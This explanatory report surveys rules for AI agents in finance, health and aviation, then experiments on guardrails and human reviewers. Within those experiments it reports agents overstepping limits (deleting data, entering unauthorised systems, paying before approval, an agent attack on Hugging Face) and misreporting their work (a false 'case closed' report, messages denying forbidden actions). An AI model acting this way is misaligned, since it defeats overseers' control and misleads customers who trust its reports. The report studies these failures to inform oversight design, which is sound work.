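Supervisors and legislators impose some of a licensed firm's limits on AI agents and recommend others, usually giving a reason. Financial firms get advice from the Financial Stability Board and from the central banks of Singapore, Thailand and the United States. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has also published an industry paper on agents, known as SAFR. The European Union's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply across sectors. In health and aviation, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have their own positions.

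| Text | Date and legal force | Limit | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board, sound practices | Draft June 2026, final October 2026; voluntary | Scope and approval | Financial stability, lasting benefit from AI, preventing harm |
| MAS, AI risk guidelines | Issued October 2026, in force October 2027; supervisory expectations | Controls in proportion to risk, including human oversight | Responsible innovation with safeguards |
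| SAFR | Industry white paper; no legal force | Scope and approval, applied as the agent acts | Safe, secure and reliable agents |
| Bank of Thailand, AI policy | 2025; supervisory guidance | More human involvement at higher risk | Responsible use of AI |
| SR 26-2 (US) | April 2026; supervisory guidance | None on agents, which fall outside it | None for limiting agents |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | People must be able to oversee, override and stop the system | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
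| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding since May 2018 | Restricts significant decisions made by software alone | The individual's rights and interests |
| FDA, device rules | Binding law; guidance revised January 2026 | Scope: a stated intended use | Safety and effectiveness |
| EASA, levels of AI | Roadmap 2023, guidance March 2024; non-binding | Human authority at each level, within a stated domain | Aviation safety |

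Financial supervisors cite the continued use of AI as one reason for their limits, while the other authorities mainly cite harm to people. The difference comes partly from their mandates. A body responsible for financial stability will cite stability to support nearly anything it recommends, and a medical regulator will cite harm to patients. The stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of what a limit does in practice.

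### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board calls its twelve non-binding practices a menu, but it strongly encourages boards and senior managers to refer to them. The law firm Linklaters points out that supervisors may still come to judge firms against them. A bank that ignores the practices could then have trouble defending its agent to an examiner.

Four of the twelve practices in the Financial Stability Board's June draft concern the whole organisation and the other eight concern the life cycle of each AI use, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). Only the tenth is about human oversight. Besides boundaries and approvals, it suggested restricting an agent's contact with outside systems until the firm is confident that the contact is safe. The draft also recommended limits on agents under other headings. Under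 cyber security, for example, it advised giving agents and their sub-agents only the permissions their tasks need.

The draft offered firms three controls for payments: requiring one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value, keeping the agent out of the payment system so that a person has to execute each transfer, and keeping an audit trail. The draft set no figure for the threshold, and a per-transaction threshold doesn't limit the total. If a bank requires approval above, say, $10,000, its agent can send a hundred payments of $9,900 and move nearly $1 million without approval. A cap on the daily total would close this gap, as would having a person execute the transfers.

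For highly autonomous systems such as agents, the draft described a form of oversight called "human-in-command", in which people decide how much autonomy to allow, set guardrails and manage the overall impact. The Board did not recommend approval of every action as the norm for agents because an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps, and people cannot watch them all in real time as use grows. The draft described approval of each decision as suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, such as for a health insurance claim. In one of its case studies, The Asian Banker reports, staff approve every fraud rule that an agent proposes but do not have to approve each payment that the rule later blocks.

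The Financial Stability Board also addressed nominal approval. Its draft treats oversight as meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and the Board lists the idea that human involvement ensures effective oversight as a misconception. It says firms should reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions and investigate those who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. The bank whose officers spend three seconds reviewing each write would fail this standard, even if its log is complete. However, an unbroken run of approvals could also mean that the agent is accurate. To find out, the bank would have to send its reviewers some cases it knows to be wrong.

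The final text of 15 October 2026 is stricter about agents. It adds the risk-based triggers for approval and, CNA reports, calls more intensive oversight "critical" in higher-risk uses. The Board attributed the change to feedback on the draft, growing interest in agents among financial firms, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. Policymakers had also become more worried after several incidents, including the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent.

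The value of a trigger depends on how the firm writes it. If a bank tells its agent to ask before any "high-risk" payment, the agent may have to judge which payments are high-risk, and it can judge wrongly. If the bank instead requires approval for any payment to a new recipient, its software can enforce the rule and an auditor can test it.

The Board also withdrew its June proposal that firms adapt their human resources controls to agents, treating them as "synthetic employees". According to CNA, the final text instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. An employee told to clear a backlog of fraud alerts usually knows not to close them all unread, but an agent might do so unless the bank withholds the power to close alerts or checks how the agent uses it.

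Like the draft, the final text gives both preventing harm and keeping agents in use as reasons for limits. On harm, DIGIT reports that it describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. The case illustrates the use of a scope limit, since an agent without permission to delete files can try and fail, but one case cannot show how often such manipulation succeeds. On continued use, the final text lists risks to firms of not adopting AI. PYMNTS quotes two of them, "reduced competitiveness" and a weaker capacity to detect and manage cyber threats. Weak cyber defences may also hurt customers, but reduced competitiveness is mainly a problem for the firm.

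In some passages of its June draft, the Financial Stability Board treated limits as an alternative to switching a system off. If an AI system performs badly in testing, a firm can update, redevelop or retire it, but it can also add human oversight or confine the system to lower-risk work "until concerns abate". The Board added that such measures may be only temporary. Here the limits keep the system in use, although confining it to lower-risk work also prevents harm if that work really is less risky.

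The same draft also lets the firm decide when a risk is too high. If a supplier reveals too little about its system, and no extra control brings the risk within the firm's agreed appetite, the firm "may decide not to use" the system. The firm's board sets that appetite alongside the business strategy, and might accept a rate of wrongful rejections that no applicant would accept. In a footnote, the Board observed that a biased model can be justified if the bias fits the firm's risk appetite and complies with the law. An applicant's protection therefore comes mainly from the law.

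### Singapore, Thailand and the United States

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, proposed guidelines on AI risk management on 13 November 2025 (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, 2025). They cover oversight, risk systems, controls over the life of an AI system, and the staff and skills a firm needs. MAS issued the final version on 7 October 2026, and it takes effect a year later. It applies to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, expressly including agents (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*).

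A firm that departs from an MAS guideline commits no offence, but MAS can consider the departure when it assesses the firm's risk. This gives the firm a reason to comply that has little to do with any particular customer. The guidelines' stated purpose also concerns the continued use of AI. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of MAS, said that clear expectations would help firms use AI and that the guidelines would enable responsible innovation with safeguards, as Techgoondu (2025) reports. The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, addressed its letter to the Financial Stability Board (GFMA (2026)) to her as leader of the Board's AI workstream, so similar recommendations from MAS and the Board are not fully independent.

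The guidelines deal mainly with how a firm manages AI, while SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime) covers the moment an agent acts. It sets out how a firm authorises an agent's actions, how it brings in a person, and what it records at each decision, according to Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*. For the loan agent, this would mean checking before each write to the bank's systems whether the agent has authority to make the change, whether an officer must approve it, and what to record. Fintech News Singapore describes SAFR as a potential approach, and a bank can follow the guidelines without adopting it.

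Under the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy on AI in financial services, firms similarly remain responsible for what their AI does, and people should be more closely involved where the risk is higher. The policy does not set a single level of autonomy for all financial AI.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance on *model risk management*, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI. "SR" letters tell banks what Federal Reserve examiners expect, and this one covers the testing, independent validation and monitoring of the quantitative models that banks rely on. If a loan agent calls a conventional credit-scoring model, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent that decides when to call it and what to do with the score.

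Even with the exclusion, US banks must operate safely, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell rejected applicants either the reasons or that they can ask for them. But SR 26-2 does not specify how much validation an agent needs. Cautious banks may apply the old methods anyway, and others may do little until an examiner objects.

### European law and the person who can step in

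Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest to a general rule that a person must take part in decisions. It gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the law's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, another law authorises it, or the individual has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the individual obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

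A lender can therefore run its loan agent at tier T4 under one of these exceptions, as long as a rejected applicant can have a person review her case. The review happens after the decision, and only if the applicant asks for it. This costs the lender much less than having a person review every file, but it doesn't help an applicant who doesn't suspect a mistake.

Lenders cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token reviewer. Guidelines from the European data protection authorities require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. So the bank whose officers spend three seconds on each write may legally be making solely automated decisions, and it would also drop from T2 to T3 on Hsu and colleagues' scale. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union went further, holding in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score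 can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives the score draws strongly on it.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the circumstances, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

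A high-risk system can act without a person approving each decision, as long as the overseer can monitor it properly and step in. The article makes one clear exception, for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police, migration and border uses. The legislators evidently thought a mistaken identification was serious enough to justify two reviews.

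The high-risk category includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, set prices for life and health insurance, or decide who is eligible for public benefits. It excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A consumer loan agent therefore comes under Article 14, while the card-fraud system at T4 does not.

The European Union postponed these duties in July 2026. For listed uses such as consumer credit, they now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so until then a consumer in Europe has a better claim to human review after a decision than to a system designed for human oversight.

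### Approval for a defined domain

Medical regulators come closer to licensing autonomy itself. Under US law, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device if the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice and need not rely mainly on the software. Software that makes a diagnosis in the clinician's place generally does count as a device, and its maker normally needs the FDA's authorisation before selling it. The FDA kept the condition that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation when it revised its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026.

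In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It was authorised only for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease, photographed with a specified camera. It could only tell patients to see an eye specialist or to return for another screening in a year. In Feng and colleagues' terms, it has high autonomy but very low agency, since it cannot prescribe a drug or book an operation. IDx-DR contains no language model and so is not an AI agent, but its authorisation shows that a regulator can accept a decision made without a clinician if the system's domain is small enough to test.

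A fixed authorisation could keep a manufacturer on an outdated model. US law therefore allows a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes future changes to its software, how it will test them and what their effects might be. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This partly answers the objection that limits lag behind what models can do. It works for changes the manufacturer can describe in advance, such as retraining on images from another camera. But a supplier that replaces the language model behind an agent may not be able to describe the new model's behaviour before testing it.

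EASA classifies AI by the division of work between people and machines. At Level 1, the AI assists a person. At Level 2, the person and the AI work as a team, and the AI can carry out decisions and actions under human supervision. Level 3 is advanced automation, which a person can override (3A) or cannot (3B). EASA's guidance of March 2024 covers only Levels 1 and 2 and requires applicants to define the conditions in which their system is designed to work (its operational design domain). An aircraft maker can use this guidance to prepare an AI assistant for a pilot, but has no equivalent guidance for an AI that replaces the pilot's judgement.

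Banking supervision has no counterpart to the FDA's decision on IDx-DR. The supervisor licenses the bank, and the bank decides which agents to run, in what domain and with which approvals. If BNY's 20,000 agent-building employees each had to submit an agent for prior approval, the supervisor would face a very long queue. Agents also change more often than retinal cameras do. Another argument against prior approval is that a bank can often reopen a mistaken credit refusal, while a missed diagnosis can lead to a patient losing her sight. That argument is weaker for irreversible payments and for applicants who lose a house while the bank corrects its mistake.

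The drawback of the banking approach is that nobody outside the bank has to test an agent before customers use it. The supervisory texts encourage firms to define domains and permissions, but a bank can show that it follows most of them using only its own documents. The bounded claims that Hsu and colleagues propose would bring banking closer to the medical arrangement if an independent assessor tested them.

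### Vague rules and proportionality

Critics complain that the financial texts leave too much unspecified. Andrew J Devin, who responded to the Financial Stability Board's consultation as an individual, called the draft "directionally strong". But he objected that neither existing rules nor the initiatives the Board cites specify what evidence would let someone verify, reconstruct and defend a particular decision that relied on AI. The draft did recommend recording the agent's reasoning at each decision point, the tools and data it used, and the outcome. Such a log may not be enough, though. It could show that the loan agent read a payslip, recorded an income of $5,200 and obtained an officer's approval, without showing whether the officer compared the figure with the payslip.

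A second gap concerns the most capable models. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) notes that the practices were not developed to address the risks of frontier models. The June draft does discuss models that find and exploit security flaws by themselves, but mainly as a threat to a bank's defences. For a bank that wants to use such a model in its own agent, the draft gives general advice on permissions and testing but does not define when the model would be too capable for the controls around it.

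The industry group GFMA, however, asked the Board to keep the practices principles-based and not turn them into prescriptive rules. Supervisors also argue for *proportionality*, meaning that controls should match the size of the firm and the risk of the use. Gan Kim Yong, the chairman of MAS, said that principles help firms apply risk management proportionately as AI evolves, according to Fintech News Singapore. A detailed rule written for one generation of agents may be useless for the next. A rule strict enough for a large bank's payment agent would waste money at a small insurer whose agent only searches the company's manuals.

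This case is convincing for the small insurer. But proportionality works only if firms assess risk correctly, and the importance of a task is a poor guide to the risk of the agent that does it. FStech's *FSB urges financial institutions to impose strict controls on AI deployment* quotes a warning from the Board's draft that an agent with a low-materiality task can still be high-risk because of what it can access. For example, an agent that tidies meeting notes may also be able to read the customer database. A firm also saves money when it rates its own agent as low-risk, so a supervisor who relies on proportionality needs to check the ratings.

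A supervisor could set precise reporting requirements while leaving each bank free to choose its approval thresholds. All banks would report how often reviewers reject an action, how many errors reviewers miss in a test sample, and which agents the bank has restricted or withdrawn. Supervisors could then learn something about the effect of the limits by comparing banks that have similar agents but different limits. The comparison would be rough, since cautious banks probably differ in other ways too.

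Without figures like these, no one can tell from the rules whether limits work. A requirement for human approval is evidence that a regulator considers approval useful or necessary for accountability, but the regulator may be wrong that it is useful. The Financial Stability Board illustrated its practices with case studies from firms. These show that firms can put such controls in place, but they do not compare error rates with and without them. The high-risk duties in Article 14 and the Singaporean guidelines have yet to take effect, so it will be some time before compliance data can show whether errors fell.

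## Controlled tests of agents with and without limits

A controlled test can compare how often an agent goes wrong on the same task with and without a limit. Several research teams ran such tests in 2026 and found that software meant to block forbidden actions did so reliably. The effect on finished work varied much more, with some agents completing more tasks under limits and others completing fewer.

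### The bounded-autonomy experiment

Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, placed a layer of software between a language model and a business application that stores clients, tasks and invoices. They ran 25 scenarios with the layer's checks on and again with them off. They deliberately chose a cheap and fairly weak model, GPT-4o-mini. With the checks on, the agent completed 23 tasks and made no unsafe change to the data. With the checks off, it completed 17 and twice changed the wrong client's record.

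Developers write a *typed action* for each thing the agent can do, such as creating a client. The definition lists the fields the action needs, the permission the user must hold, and the function in the business application that performs it. The model can only propose one of these actions and fill in its fields, and it cannot access the database directly. *Permission filtering* then hides from the model any action the current user isn't allowed to take. One user in the test had permission for three of the six actions. When that user asked the agent to create a client, it replied that it didn't have that capability.

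After the model proposes an action, *validation* checks the permission again, looks for missing fields and applies the rules the application already uses for manual work. If a check fails, the data stay unchanged and the model gets an error that describes the problem. For workflows that need supervision, *confirmation* holds the proposed actions until the user approves them, removes some or cancels. The application then runs the approved actions through its own security checks.

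To create the agent they call unconstrained, Sohail and Haider switched off permission filtering, validation and confirmation together. They kept the typed actions and the application's own checks on users and on workspaces, the separate areas where teams store their data. The agent could therefore still take only six actions, so the experiment compares a tightly limited agent with a loosely limited one.

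The counts below follow from the percentages that Sohail and Haider report for the seven families of scenario.

| Scenario family | Trials | Completed, checks on | Completed, checks off |
|---|---|---|---|
| User lacks permission for the action | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Request leaves out required details | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Name matches several records | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Several linked actions | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Record belongs to another workspace | 3 | 3 | 3 |
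| Routine request | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Developers have not yet published the action | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 25 | 23 | 17 |

In eight of these trials, the correct outcome was no action, for example because the user didn't have permission for the action they requested. "Completed" therefore includes proper refusals.

Sohail and Haider attribute much of the improvement to feedback. In one trial, a user asked the agent to create a client called Acme but gave no contact details. With validation on, the error message listed the missing email address and phone number, the agent asked the user for them, and the task took one round. With validation off, the application returned only "Failed to create client", and the agent guessed values until its third attempt succeeded. Sohail and Haider count this task as complete and safe, but if the saved values were also guesses, the new record contains invented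 contact details.

Feedback of this kind saved time on the four incomplete requests, but the agent completed all of them with or without it. Three of the six extra completions were requests with ambiguous names, where the error listed the matching records and the user picked one. Another was a routine request on which a vague error message had misled the agent. The other two involved linked actions, such as creating a client and then an invoice for that client. Without the confirmation step, the agent sent all the actions in quick succession and every such workflow failed. Sohail and Haider think the pause gave the model a workable pace. A program that waited for the client record to exist before requesting the invoice might have done as well without anyone's approval.

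### Why the ordinary checks missed the wrong record

A user asked the agent to update John's phone number in a workspace that held John Smith, John Doe and John Williams. With the checks off, the agent picked one of them, saved the change and reported success, and the user then found that it had picked the wrong one. The request had passed the application's own checks that the user could edit clients, that the client belonged to the workspace and that the phone number had a valid format. If the user had meant the John the agent picked, the request would have been identical, so no check on permissions or formats could have caught the error.

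With the checks on, the software searched for the name first. When it found three matches, it listed them for the user instead of choosing one. Sohail and Haider claim that only their layer can catch this kind of error, but any application could have the same rule, and many already have staff enter a unique customer number. The rule also fails if the user means a John whose record is in another workspace and the search finds exactly one John in this one, because the software then changes the wrong record. A loan officer who checks the applicant's name and date of birth before approving a change could notice such an error.

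### How strong the result is

An agent that made no unsafe changes in 25 trials could still have a true rate as high as about 11%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. An agent with that rate would make no unsafe changes in 25 trials about one time in twenty. This bound averages over requests with very different risks. The wrong-record changes arose only in the four trials with ambiguous names, and making no unsafe changes in four trials is compatible with a rate of up to about 53% on such requests.

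Sohail and Haider argue that permission filtering and workspace checks need no statistics because they are code and would give the same result in a hundred runs. This is right as long as the code has no bugs. One of their own typed actions lacked default values, which caused five validation failures in a row until somebody fixed it. The argument also does not cover ambiguous names, where they accept that success depends partly on the model.

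The evidence on completion is somewhat better. The same 25 scenarios ran under both conditions, so the trials were paired. Six scenarios had different outcomes, all better with the checks. If the checks had no effect, all six would favor the same condition about 3% of the time. Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.07, above the customary threshold of 0.05, if the two sets of trials were treated as independent. However, the six scenarios come from only three families, and scenarios in one family tend to fail for the same reason, so they are weaker evidence than six independent results. The paired method gives almost no support to the difference in safety, because it rests on two pairs, which would favor the same condition half the time by chance.

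A person helped the agent in eight of the 25 trials with the checks on and in none with the checks off. Part of the improvement therefore came from users who chose the right John or approved the right plan. The experiment did not test what happens when users choose carelessly.

Sohail and Haider built the system, wrote the scenarios and ran the trials themselves. They deliberately included many scenarios that provoke failures, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use. On the six routine requests, the gap was one task. They have not yet switched off the checks one at a time, so it is unknown which checks a company could do without. The manual condition, with its perfect completion and 81 seconds per action, involved no trials, and its times are industry benchmarks. They also do not describe a regulated setting. Their application manages a company's client relations, and a bank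 or hospital would have to repeat the test on its own work.

### Rule checks with other models

Other teams have found that software can enforce rules that models break when the rules are only in their instructions. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tested agents on three sets of simulated tasks, including MedAgentBench, which covers clinical work. With the rules only in the instructions, the agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Simple code that checked each call before it ran removed a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues judge that code can enforce 74% of the requirements they analysed, which leaves about a quarter to the model or to a person.

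A better model reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them. Hong and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20% on customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark. An organisation that cannot tolerate any unauthorised payments would still want the code.

The effect on task completion is less settled. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), agents worked on τ²-bench tasks with and without a guard that checks every call against a formally written policy. The guard reduced the number of forbidden calls that changed data from at least 33 to zero. When it only refused calls, task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9%, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.007). When it also explained its refusals, success was 70.9%, and the remaining loss was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Both versions enforced the same rules, so this supports Sohail and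 Haider's view that feedback matters.

The average combines opposite effects on different models. Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, gained 4.4 percentage points under the guard with explanations, while the larger Qwen3.8-27B lost 6.5. One possible reason is that the larger model broke fewer rules to begin with, so the guard had fewer failures to correct but could still interrupt work that was going well. If that pattern holds for other models, an organisation that upgrades its model should retest its guard along with its agent.

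*NOMOS* (2026) reports a similar split between types of work. Checks compiled from a written policy raised success on airline tasks and made it more consistent when the agent repeated a task. On retail tasks, the checks had the opposite effect. The store allowed one modification per order, so an agent that changed the items first could no longer change the address. The rules allowed that first change, and refusing later actions could not undo it. Because the agent failed with or without the checks, the paper attributes the result to the order of the steps.

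Agents also differ in how they respond to being stopped. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a scenario in which an agent must complete certain steps before it issues a refund. Without a software guard, agents refunded too early in 9, 18 and 5 of 30 trials under three different arrangements. With a guard, they did so in none of 60 trials. But completion did not necessarily rise, because some models could not return to the task after a correct refusal. In *CHI-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated healthcare workflows, one agent kept receiving errors about its date format, so it gave up on the forms. It then wrote a report claiming that it had finished the assessment and closed the case, though it had saved none of this. Validation had kept badly formatted dates out of the record, but a care manager who trusted the report would have believed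 that the patient had a care plan.

Results for a weak model such as GPT-4o-mini may not carry over to the best current models, which make different mistakes. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, tested models on 150 tasks at a simulated online shop. GPT-4o, asked for high-priority tickets, put "high" in the ticket status field. Validation can catch that mistake if the field accepts only listed values. GPT-5 overlooked a customer who wanted a refund for a package that had already arrived, so it did not reclassify the ticket as a return. Validation would not catch this mistake, because the old category was also valid in format.

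Confirmation may stay useful for longer. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health agents that deal directly with patients, GPT-5.4 followed the workflow in 98% of cases. The stronger agents' remaining failures were mostly skipped confirmations and unverified tool results. Software can enforce confirmation, but with so few failures left, doing so would prevent fewer errors per thousand requests.

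### Fixed pipelines and freer agents in a simulated bank

An organisation can go further than checking an agent's actions by setting the order of the agent's steps. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) compared both approaches under banking rules. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, simulated a retail bank with 11 groups of rules paraphrased from European law, such as a borrower's right to withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days. Four models that a bank could run on its own computers each handled 156 customer cases under five arrangements.

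In the fixed pipeline, the bank's software looked up everything relevant and gave the model a case file, and the model returned one list of actions. In the free loop, the model chose each lookup and action itself, for up to twenty steps. Another arrangement added a reviewer to the free loop, a second copy of the same model that could block any message or any action that changed data. A case counted as correct if the agent did everything required and nothing forbidden.

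| Model | Fixed pipeline | Free loop | Free loop with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 92.9% |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 93.6% |
| gemma-4-31b | 93.6% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| All four | 90.5% | 88.8% | 92.1% |

Making the agent follow fixed steps made little difference. The pipeline's overall lead of 1.7 percentage points is about 11 cases out of 624, which could be chance. Huyut had predicted that free agents would more often act in the wrong order, for example by disclosing account details before checking the customer's identity. Neither the pipeline nor the free loop did so in the 144 episodes that tested each of them for this. On the group of rules that requires a check that a complex investment suits the customer, the free loop was correct 100% of the time and the pipeline 94%.

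The reviewer helped more. It cut the share of cases with a violation from 9.6% to 6.4%, and agents refused permitted requests no more often than before. It also used about 1.8 times as many input tokens, the units of text for which suppliers usually charge. The reviewer did not help with the 14-day withdrawal period, where 67% of cases were correct with or without it. Agents often miscounted the days, and the reviewer probably miscounted them in the same way. A few lines of ordinary code can count days correctly, so a bank would do better to use code for that calculation than to add another reviewer.

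Withholding a payment tool removes a danger, but restricting agents' access to the rules did harm in some cases. When agents could see the bank's manual only by searching it, qwen3.8-flash-next's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 82.1%, while deepseek-v4-flash's rose from 84.6% to 89.7%. Across all four models, violations were more common when the search missed the relevant section (17.1%) than when it found it (10.3%).

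Huyut also compared what agents did with what they told customers. In 26% of violations, the agent took the forbidden action and then sent the customer a message denying it. The analysis was exploratory and used language models as judges, with a human check. If it is right, a compliance officer who read only the conversations would record about a quarter of the bank's rule violations as correct refusals, so she would also need the log of actions.

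The other comparisons of freer and more tightly directed agents are harder to interpret. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) gave an agent the same 12 tasks with brief, vague instructions and with instructions that specified files and formats. The detailed instructions improved accuracy on most tasks and made no difference on several others, at a similar overall cost. But nothing forced the agent to follow them, so the experiment measures the effect of clear instructions at least as much as the effect of reduced autonomy. On general reasoning tasks, *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) found that agents which choose their own steps use more computing power than fixed workflows. But people had tuned those workflows by hand, and a fair comparison would include their time.

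### Knowing when to hand over

Some limits depend on the agent recognising when a person should answer a question. *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (Sarkar, 2026) presents a test harness for this decision, using rules from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. The agent can look up a provision, cite it, answer the question or escalate to a qualified person. The agent does not change any records, so the harness tests its judgement about scope more than its actions.

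Each task is labelled by whether the agent should escalate it. Sarkar generated the labels from templates, without a compliance professional. The tasks labelled for escalation include requests for a legal opinion, demands for a guarantee and questions about provisions that do not exist. A layer of fixed rules outside the model blocks any answer that cites no provision and sends the question to a person. Sarkar also designed this layer to escalate questions that exceed the agent's competence.

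On 12 tasks, the rule layer raised *escalation recall*, the share of cases needing a person that reached one, from zero to 67%. The rate of unsafe actions fell from 33% to 8%. *Escalation precision*, the share of escalations that were warranted, was also 67%. If a quarter of the tasks needed a person, as Sarkar's settings imply, the agent escalated only three tasks, two of them correctly. The agent in this run was a simple word-matching program, not a language model, and it completed only a quarter of the tasks even with the rules on.

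Sarkar ran two trials of eight tasks each with a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B. The rule layer never intervened, because the model cited some provision whenever it answered. Requiring a citation does not test whether the agent should have answered the question at all. A bank's agent could meet the requirement by citing a genuine lending rule in a legal opinion it should not have given.

The untrained model's escalation recall also differed between Sarkar's two trials, at 100% in one and 50% in the other, although both used the same tasks, settings and random seed. Perhaps two of the eight tasks needed a person, in which case one changed answer would account for the difference. Sohail and Haider ran each scenario only once per condition, so their results on ambiguous names could be unstable for the same reason.

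### Compliance by construction

*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) aims to make some violations impossible instead of catching them. In this approach, called *compliance by construction*, a formal model of the process determines which step comes next, and the language model only carries out that step. The paper's example is drug manufacturing, where a company that finds a contaminated raw material must classify the problem, contain it, find the cause, approve a remedy and check that it worked. The person who investigates cannot also approve the remedy.

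At the classification step, the software gives the language model the incident report and the relevant procedures, and accepts only "minor", "major" or "critical" as an answer. A "critical" rating automatically requires the company to notify the regulator. The software gives the agent no way to skip the step, invent a fourth category or move on to the remedy without approval.

The design does not ensure that the classification is correct. If the model calls a critical contamination "major", the software accepts the answer, the duty to notify never arises, and the audit trail shows a process that followed every rule. Rombach and colleagues acknowledge that such errors of meaning can still occur, and propose separate checks for them and human review when the model is uncertain. They also assume that somebody has already translated the regulations correctly into a formal process. They have not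 yet shown that the whole design is practical.

Experimental results differ on how often the guarantee would matter. Huyut's agents almost never took steps in the wrong order, but the unguarded agents in the refund scenario often did. In *Bank-World* (2026), which tested four models on 50 simulated banking tasks, some agents made payments while approval was still pending. A payment sent too early can be irreversible, so a bank has good reason to block it in software even if its agent usually waits.

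### What the tests measure, and for which claim

These experiments are the most direct support so far for the harm-reduction claim, at least for limits that software enforces, but they measure broken rules and wrong records rather than losses to people. A wrong phone number and a payment to the wrong account each count as one unsafe action, even though only the payment could leave a customer unable to pay her rent.

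These tests provide much less evidence about the continuity claim, because each ended before anyone had to decide whether to keep the agent. Completion and delay probably influence that decision. Sohail and Haider's checks added about 1.5 seconds to each routine action but raised completion, which gives a company a reason to keep both the agent and the checks. The 6.5-point loss for Qwen3.8-27B gives a company a reason to remove the guard, even though the guard stopped every call that the policy forbade.

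Evidence on continued use has to come from organisations that run agents for months. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes one that turned its agents' recurring solutions into fixed workflows over eight months. Costs fell by more than 70% while the workload doubled. The researchers note that this was not a controlled comparison, so other changes may explain part of the saving. A bank could run a better test by randomly assigning tight limits to half its branches and loose limits to the rest. After a year, it could count the wrong records in each group and see which branches still used the agent.

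## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch errors

An approval limit reduces harm only if the reviewer notices bad actions. Long before language models existed, psychologists doubted that people could do this reliably. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) describes operators who supervise automatic equipment, such as the controls of a chemical plant. Designers automate whatever they can and leave a person to watch for faults and take over in an emergency. But people cannot pay close attention for long to a display where almost nothing happens, and operators who seldom run the plant by hand lose the skills they need when the automation fails. Both problems get worse as the system becomes more reliable. Bainbridge also noted that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is badly placed to judge whether those decisions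 are right.

A loan officer at tier T2 has an easier job in one respect, because the agent stops and asks her about each write. But if nearly every request is fine, she has little reason to examine the next one closely. Aviation researchers first described this over-reliance on machines, which is called automation bias. An officer with this bias might approve an income figure that contradicts the payslip on her screen. She might also miss that the agent skipped the income check, because nothing prompted her to look.

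### Experts who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured the bias in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

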